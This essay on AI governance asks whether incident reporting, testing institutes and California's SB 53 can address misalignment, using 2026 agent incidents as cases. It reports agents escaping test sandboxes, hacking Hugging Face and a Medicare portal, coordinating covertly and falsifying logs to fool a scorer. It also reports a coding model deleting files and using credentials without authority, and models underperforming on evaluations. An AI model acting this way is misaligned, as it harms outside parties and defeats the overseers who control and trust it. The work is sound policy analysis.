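# Reusing misuse and accident governance infrastructure against AI misalignment

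## What the infrastructure was built for and what misalignment would ask of it

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies and company practices that limit harm from artificial intelligence. Most of it is only a few years old and grew out of fears that people would use AI to commit crimes or build weapons, and that AI products would fail and hurt someone. Governments wrote rules for reporting incidents, founded institutes to test AI models and drew up identity checks for customers who rent computing power. Companies hired teams to probe their own systems. Since then, misalignment has also become a pressing problem. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who built it and the people who use it. New institutions take years to build, so it matters whether the existing ones can handle misalignment.

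The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many now run as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is harm a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. An accident is unintended harm from an AI product, caused by error, defect or poor design. The paper calls such cases mistakes and gives the example of an agent running a power grid that does not know a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it until it burns out. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers and users did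 not intend and would not accept. The paper's example is a system that gives its overseers confident answers that survive checking, although it "knows" they are wrong.

Shah and colleagues restrict misalignment to harm that a system causes knowingly, though they stretch the term to cover learned biases and cases where the system makes no attempt at concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, does not require knowledge. It counts a system as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a similarly broad definition from OpenAI. The broad version is probably more workable for governance, because an official can establish what a system did and what instructions it had,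 but will seldom be able to establish what it knew. Misalignment is also a wider idea than loss of control, in which the people responsible for a system cannot direct, correct or stop it, since a misaligned system may be quite easy to switch off.

Some events fit two of the definitions at once. In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model for programming, complained that it had deleted their files without asking. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) reports that Matt Shumer, who runs the startup OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on a Mac, and that the developer Bruno Lemos lost an entire production database. For the users this was an accident, because a defective product destroyed their work. OpenAI had already described the same pattern as misalignment. In its system card, a document of test results released two weeks before the model, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Sol was over-eager to finish tasks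 and treated actions as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited them. In one case on the card, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, and admitted only afterwards that unsaved work might be gone. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to "malfunction and misalignment".

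Whether the deletions count as an accident or as misalignment affects the remedy. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that OpenAI's inquiry found they typically happened where, among other conditions, the user had given the company's coding agent full access to the machine. Tighter permissions more or less fix the problem if it was an accident, but if it was misalignment, they only limit the damage in one setting and the tendency behind it remains. The system card offers some support for the second reading, since it also records the model searching a hidden cache for login credentials and using them without the user's authority. It is harder to say how common the deletions were because, as 李 points out, a handful of complaints on social media is not reliable statistical evidence.

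*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical mixed case in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### The machinery available for reuse

Incident reporting has the longest history. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It finds that some reporting systems are meant to help an industry learn from its errors and others to hold somebody responsible, and that few manage both, because people who fear a penalty do not report. The usual model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Because the Federal Aviation Administration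 regulates airlines, it handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate them and can promise reporters anonymity. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. AI so far has public databases that rely on press coverage and volunteers, and a few legal duties, such as those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers.

Government testing is newer. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models, largely through capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. Shah and colleagues describe how these work for misuse. Testers assemble tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, set a score at which misuse becomes plausible, and see whether the model reaches it. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that no special safeguards are necessary. Part of that argument carries over to misalignment, because a model that cannot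 run a cyberattack for a criminal also cannot run one on its own initiative. Once a model passes the threshold, though, the score doesn't show what the model would do without being asked. Measuring that requires a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Even the part of the argument that carries over assumes that the model performed as well as it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment.

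Identity checks on cloud customers come from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify and record who their customers are. Cloud versions would require the same of companies that rent out computing power, so that a hostile group could not rent it under a false name. A misaligned system might never appear in these records, since it normally runs on its developer's machines or a legitimate customer's account. The checks could still hinder it if it tried to copy itself elsewhere. Passing a cloud provider's identity verification is one of the steps in self-replication that models could not reliably complete, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

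The last reusable asset is the evaluation staff and their tools. They write test tasks, build sealed-off computing environments, attack safeguards and read logs. Little of this skill is specific to misuse. For their second line of defence against misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security: they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor what it does. Monitoring probably needs the most rebuilding, because a filter that flags harmful user requests has nothing to flag when the request is innocent. 鹭羽 reports, for example, that Lemos had asked GPT-5.6 Sol only for a small batch of test data.

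### Harm triggers and behaviour triggers

Any reporting duty needs a rule about which events count. Under a harm trigger, a company must report only events that caused a specified harm, such as a death. Under a behaviour trigger, it must report an event because of what the AI system did, whether or not harm followed.

The GPT-5.6 Sol incidents show how much harm triggers and behaviour triggers can differ in what they catch. A harm trigger would catch the lost databases if the law set a low enough threshold. It would probably miss the three wrongly deleted virtual machines, where the loss was small and happened during OpenAI's internal use of the model. A behaviour trigger for unauthorised destructive acts would catch both, and it would catch the virtual machines first, before the model reached the public. A harm trigger would have had even less to act on in an earlier episode. SiliconANGLE's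 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Its voluntary reporting framework followed in September 2026, along with six more incidents in which, by Wheatley's account, agents made up data, hid mistakes or put files on the public internet without permission. Those cases qualified mainly because of the agents' conduct, with the size of the damage secondary.

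Harm triggers also miss most near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol also deleted files belonging to the developer Joey Kudish, who had backups. In other fields, near misses far outnumber serious incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

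Lawmakers still have reasons to require reports of harm rather than behaviour. Mandatory reporting in other industries generally covers severe harm, which is comparatively easy to verify, and a low threshold can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Behaviour is also harder to define, and companies exploit vague definitions. Wei and Heim note that when American rules on vehicle defects were unclear, manufacturers denied to investigators that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the fault it had disputed.

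### Four questions for each institution

An existing institution's usefulness depends on whether it would receive evidence of misalignment, recognise it as such, and be able to act on it, and on whether the institution could be changed in time.

Evidence may go unreported because nobody at the company has it. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face only when Hugging Face contacted it. Companies also can't rely on automated alarms alone, so people who notice incidents need somewhere to report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

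Even if a misalignment incident is reported, it may be misclassified as a software bug or a hacking case. The OECD's proposed reporting form, which Sidhu and colleagues review, includes overreliance, intentional misuse and human error among its causes, although it also has room to describe a failure of the model. Testing institutes can also misjudge a model, because one that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave well for that reason.

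The aviation example is less encouraging when a body needs the power to act. NASA receives candid reports partly because it has no power to punish anyone, but for the same reason it cannot order an airline to do anything. An AI body with the same design might hear about a misaligned model early but lack the authority to keep it off the market.

Agents change faster than statutes, so the timing of amendments matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. At that pace, if a rule took two years to amend, agents would by then be capable of tasks about ten times longer than those its drafters had in mind. Amending a rule can still help. Several American states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when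 thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to Wei and Heim.

### Head start or lock-in

People who study these institutions can reasonably expect opposite things of them. One expectation is a scaffolding effect, in which an institution built for one problem makes it faster and cheaper to deal with the next. Legal authority, trained staff, access to companies' models and the trust of people who report all take years to acquire, and an agency that has them can start work on misalignment at once. Incident reporting, for example, began with safety and later spread to security breaches. There are already several examples in AI. California routes reports under SB 53 to its emergency services office, which handles them through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration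 Center* page. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats preparedness for serious incidents as an extension of the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting. The UK AI Security Institute funds a Loss of Control Observatory, which logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory draws its cases from users' posts on X, so some of the rise may come from wider use of agents or greater attention to their failures.

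The other expectation is mission lock-in, in which staff, budget, measures and allies tie an agency to the problem it was founded to address. This is a case of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become harder to depart from over time. An agency that has spent years on criminals and defective products will have investigators who look for a culprit and statistics that count damage. The available evidence also favours a focus on misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents of misuse, growing rapidly in number, whereas its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement. A manager who has to justify a budget will therefore find misuse much easier to point to. There is also a technical reason for concern. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because defences against a hostile person differ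 a good deal from those against a hostile AI system.

The case for a head start looks weakest on trust, because the trust an institution has earned in one setting does not automatically transfer to another. American railways copied the aviation reporting system, down to having NASA run it, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be any more willing to take part, given how fiercely they compete.

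*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting late may leave society exposed to serious risks. Governments can start with disclosure and reporting, which produce the evidence that later rules will need. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain ways to check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had called this approach "trust but verify". Other states have moved in a similar direction, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

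Evidence is thinnest for misalignment, so gathering more of it first is a sensible plan. But a reporting law only collects evidence about events that meet its reporting trigger. If the trigger is harm, the reports will mostly add to what governments already know about misuse and faulty products, and legislators who return to the subject may take the shortage of misalignment reports as a sign that there is little to regulate. Ziosi expects California's early choices, including how officials triage incident information, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

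## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into the systems of companies and public bodies unrelated to the agents' assigned work. In most of the documented cases, the agents were being trained or tested. The incidents are a first practical check on whether evidence of misalignment reaches anyone who can use it. The largest, a July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, is also the best documented.

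### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed test environment to contain them. The agents left each other messages on a shared internal service, escaped to the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

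OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. A second alarm followed on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the shared service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the supplier on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

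The security staff handled the software flaw quickly and largely as good practice requires. They seem to have missed that the models' conduct was itself the problem and would continue after the repair. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

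Hugging Face noticed first. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, though the blogger Simon Willison records that it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm went off inside OpenAI. Investigators following it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced. By this chronology, OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to connect the two investigations. OpenAI went public on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

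### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI then let outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

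The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible as set. They had worked out the answers they had to submit, but inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the effort was futile, as iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out.

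METR's findings on the agents' reasoning are more worrying than the motive. The agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. All the falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

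The investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with METR, including one that OpenAI had requested. They left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for inquiries of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. These are probably the most important questions for anyone concerned with misalignment. OpenAI's report discusses the third, but METR did not check its answer. METR also did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's systems or the quality of the company's response.

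OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and raised the total to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report. If the work had ended on schedule, METR would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually saw. METR never got to question the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing.

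There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the team handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR states that OpenAI made no cuts important to METR's conclusions other than those noted in the report. METR took no fee, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk that its report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A public body with the power to demand access would have less reason to worry about that.

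### Medicare, Claude and the cases that outsiders found

In the Australian case, OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent, without being asked to hack anything, broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

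Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, which is consistent with US time.) OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, in a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained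 that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The complaint was fair, but part of the delay arose in Canberra, where an email about a rogue agent was handled as a software bug report.

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic looked for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told its model Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of data by hacking a fictional target, and had told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

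In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model compromised a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

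Willison (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also attacked a real website in another misconfigured Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name as a real one. Axios reports that Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and in July the UK AISI found agents exceeding the limits of its own tests.

Outsiders brought several other cases to light. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki, which the agents had used as a private message board for roughly two months. The agents had resisted when the wiki's moderator tried to remove the posts. OpenAI acknowledged the episode after Reuters reported it on 4 September, and called it a misalignment incident (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*).

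For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) then searched the public records of a web security service. They found agent activity going back to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident, and linked at least some of it to OpenAI. The records include three attempts to hack providers of public data, one of which targeted the same Australian health institute. That attempt took place on 20 and 21 June, just after the Medicare breach, so agents may have returned to the institute after the first failure.

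The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the FBI's crime data service and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public, but they also tried to create accounts and find exposed configuration files (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

In October, AI agents targeted the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data. This happened during a third-party alignment evaluation, so a test meant to measure misalignment affected an outside organisation.

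### Misalignment, persistence or poor test design

An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its task counts as misaligned because of the means it used, unless it had good reason to think the target was part of the exercise. The companies' explanations are mostly about how far the circumstances excuse what the models did.

OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face attack was misaligned behaviour but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that the tasks contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products.

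The broken test explains why the agents looked for a way round it, but not why they treated another company's servers as an acceptable one. OpenAI's account of training suggests that they had learned to. In the training runs behind the research model, cheating and unauthorised probing became more frequent over time, and some of it earned the model a reward. Over-persistence therefore looks more like a form of misalignment than a rival explanation. The hundredfold reduction is good news for customers, but OpenAI measured it in preliminary experiments, and the research setting where the attack happened lacked the product safeguards.

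Anthropic goes further and describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. This is persuasive for much of what happened, because Claude had been told to attack and assured that nothing around it was real. A human contestant might well have made the same mistake.

But in all four runs of the first incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that this was not ideal behaviour. A model can also be misaligned without having a goal of its own.

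Other organisations put less weight on what the models believed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same level of its loss-of-control scale because the models crossed their boundaries and acted on real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. An official can apply that standard without reading a model's reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to also investigate the "motives" behind the most serious cases. Such investigations require the kind of access that OpenAI granted in August.

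The Medicare incident is arguably the clearest case of misalignment, although we know much less about that agent's reasoning than about that of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare agent was doing research, so a hacking exercise or a fictional target can't explain the break-in. Ordinary security failures contributed, since the Medicare portal had a vulnerability and Hugging Face's users had left credentials exposed. Those weaknesses determined where the agents could get in, but fixing them would not make the agents less ready to try. The attack on the namesake website in OpenAI's Irregular test is the weakest case of misalignment, because the model mistook the site for its assigned target.

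### Dates of discovery and disclosure

The table counts delays from the first known day of each incident. For incidents that outside researchers discovered, it counts to the date their findings became public, so those delays are upper limits. "Voluntary" means that the developer disclosed the incident before an outsider exposed it, whether or not a law required a report.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | First told | Start to discovery | Discovery to telling | Voluntary? |
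|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on urlquery.net | 6 March | By 23 September, Cable and colleagues | The public, 23 September | Up to 201 days | n/a | No |
| 55 websites | March | By 28 September, Asymmetric Security | The public, 28 September | Up to 181–211 days | n/a | No |
| Claude and three organisations | April | 24 July, Anthropic | The organisations, 27 July | 85–114 days | 3 days | Yes |
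| German wiki | 24 May | By 4 September, Nightingale collective | The public, 4 September | Up to 103 days | n/a | No |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, OpenAI | Services Australia, 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Yes, to the agency |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, Hugging Face; 20 July, OpenAI | The public, 16 July, by Hugging Face; Hugging Face, 20 July, by OpenAI | Up to 2 days; 9 days | 3 days; same day | Partly: the breach was public, its source unknown |

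Hugging Face found its intruders within two days, faster than anyone else in the table, because an AI agent that steals credentials sets off many of the same alarms as a human intruder. But it could not tell whose agent it was. The wiki's moderator likewise saw thousands of unwanted posts, with no indication that they came from OpenAI. Existing security defences can therefore catch some misaligned agents, but the victim sees only an unexplained intrusion, and the developer's records are needed to establish that a model did it and why. Most victims did not detect the breach themselves. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of theirs from the developers.

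The developers discovered incidents largely by going back through old records. Anthropic took one day to find incidents that had been in its files for about three months or more. Asymmetric Security had begun its investigation only days before it published. In both cases the evidence already existed and nobody had searched it for this purpose, so a duty to review test records regularly might shorten the delays considerably at modest cost. That duty would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI's alarms of 27 June and 5 July were prompt, but the company did not understand what its agents had done to Hugging Face until 23 days after the first alarm.

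The time between discovering an incident and telling the victim varied widely, even within OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. It may have felt less urgency about that breach because nobody outside the company is known to have been aware of it, whereas the Hugging Face breach was already public. OpenAI may also have needed the time to sort through everything it had found in its review.

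The number of incidents awaiting review may be very large. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have had tens of thousands of agent security incidents, most with no known harm. Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, asks about the rest. The incidents with no known harm also matter, because a harm trigger would exclude them and they probably include most of the early warnings. If the figure is roughly right, the six rows above are a skewed sample of incidents that touched an outsider or left traces in public records. Cable and colleagues could not have found an agent that misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network.

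Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the wiki episode proved the need for mandatory disclosure. Outside researchers were the first to publicize three of the six incidents in the table, which supports his case. The best argument against it is Anthropic's review, which covered incidents that no outsider had exposed. But Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI's disclosure, which itself followed Hugging Face's.

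## State incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already required AI companies to report serious incidents under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. State officials decided that the break-in did not qualify. According to Ziosi, the law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so California's definition of a reportable incident matters beyond the state.

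The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers misalignment in its opening findings, which include a concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through loss of control, as well as through hacking and biological attacks. The problem is in the bill's later list of events that a company has to report.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, only the attorney general can seek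 a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
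- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

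The weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control clauses apply only if there is harm, and only the deception clause is triggered by a model's behaviour. The public could easily have expected broader reporting. A press release on the California State Senate website, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report, without mentioning death or injury.

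### How the bill narrowed in 2025

The press release would have described the July 2025 version of the bill more accurately. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out a much wider definition of an incident. Amendments had narrowed that definition by the time the committee heard the bill again on 11 September. According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the changes included limiting some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm".

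| Clause | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed | Trigger as signed | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results | Harm | No |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk, set at more than 100 people or $1 billion | The same, set at more than 50 people or $1 billion | Harm | No |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Harm | No |
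| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Behaviour | Arguably |

The change to the weights clause was probably the most harmful. Stealing a model's weights does not injure anyone by itself, so any injury would come later, from what the thief or the model did next. By then a report would be little use as a warning. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to an outside server would now fall under the clause only once somebody was hurt.

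Legislators removed property damage from the loss-of-control clause, so it now counts only under the catastrophe clause, and only above $1 billion. They had a reasonable case for narrowing the loss-of-control clause. The July wording set no minimum for property damage, and the law does not define loss of control, so a developer might have had to report every case in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's files. But legislators could have dealt with that by setting a minimum loss.

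The committee describes the amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener told the committee that the bill's supporters had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

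### Why the breach fell below the threshold

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was clearly right about the clauses that require a report only when a specified harm occurs. OpenAI had temporarily lost control of its agents, and they had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

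The deception clause is a closer call. It first requires that the model deceive its developer. The best evidence of this is METR's finding that some agents falsified their records to fool the automated scorer. A program that reads an agent's records to catch cheating is a form of monitoring, so this arguably counts as deception against OpenAI, even though no such check existed. The stolen credentials do not meet this requirement, because the agents used them against Hugging Face, not OpenAI. For the same reason, the clause would not cover the agents that impersonated Epoch AI's staff in October. It also would not cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment without hiding its actions.

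The deception must also take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible because developers deliberately try to make their models deceive them, and would otherwise have to report many of the tests in which they succeed. It should not exclude the Hugging Face breach, because ExploitGym was a hacking test and there is no sign that OpenAI meant it to elicit deception. However, Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". An official who read the exception that broadly would exclude most of the known incidents of 2026, because they occurred during training or testing.

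The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. The law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. About 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered, which is close to the conduct described in the law's own definition. But the falsified records were small trials, and OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. The wording also seems to require that the deception itself demonstrate the risk, so the scale of the attack may not count. The developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. Few companies would want to file a report, because they would have to state in writing that their own model had become materially more likely to contribute to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

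Snow's answer was defensible given what was public at the time, because METR did not publish its findings on falsified records until late August. Cal OES also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but Cal OES treated the breach as an ordinary security incident and did not address the fact that an AI system started it.

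The hearing had the same slant. The legislature's committees on cybersecurity and privacy had scheduled it before the news broke. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, opened with the threat from criminals and state-backed hackers. He told legislators that AI's ability to speed up attacks does not mean that a model "independently chooses a target", although OpenAI's agents had chosen Hugging Face as a target a month earlier. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, more directly described the recent incidents as a case "where there's no attacker at all".

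In its briefing paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tells legislators that companies must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper leaves out the deception clause, the only part of the incident definition written with a misaligned model in mind.

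The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. Its deception clause did not require any increase in catastrophic risk, so the falsified records might have been enough to trigger it. Its loss-of-control clause could also have applied if Hugging Face had suffered any damage to its property. The final law therefore did not cover the breach largely because of amendments made in the bill's last weeks.

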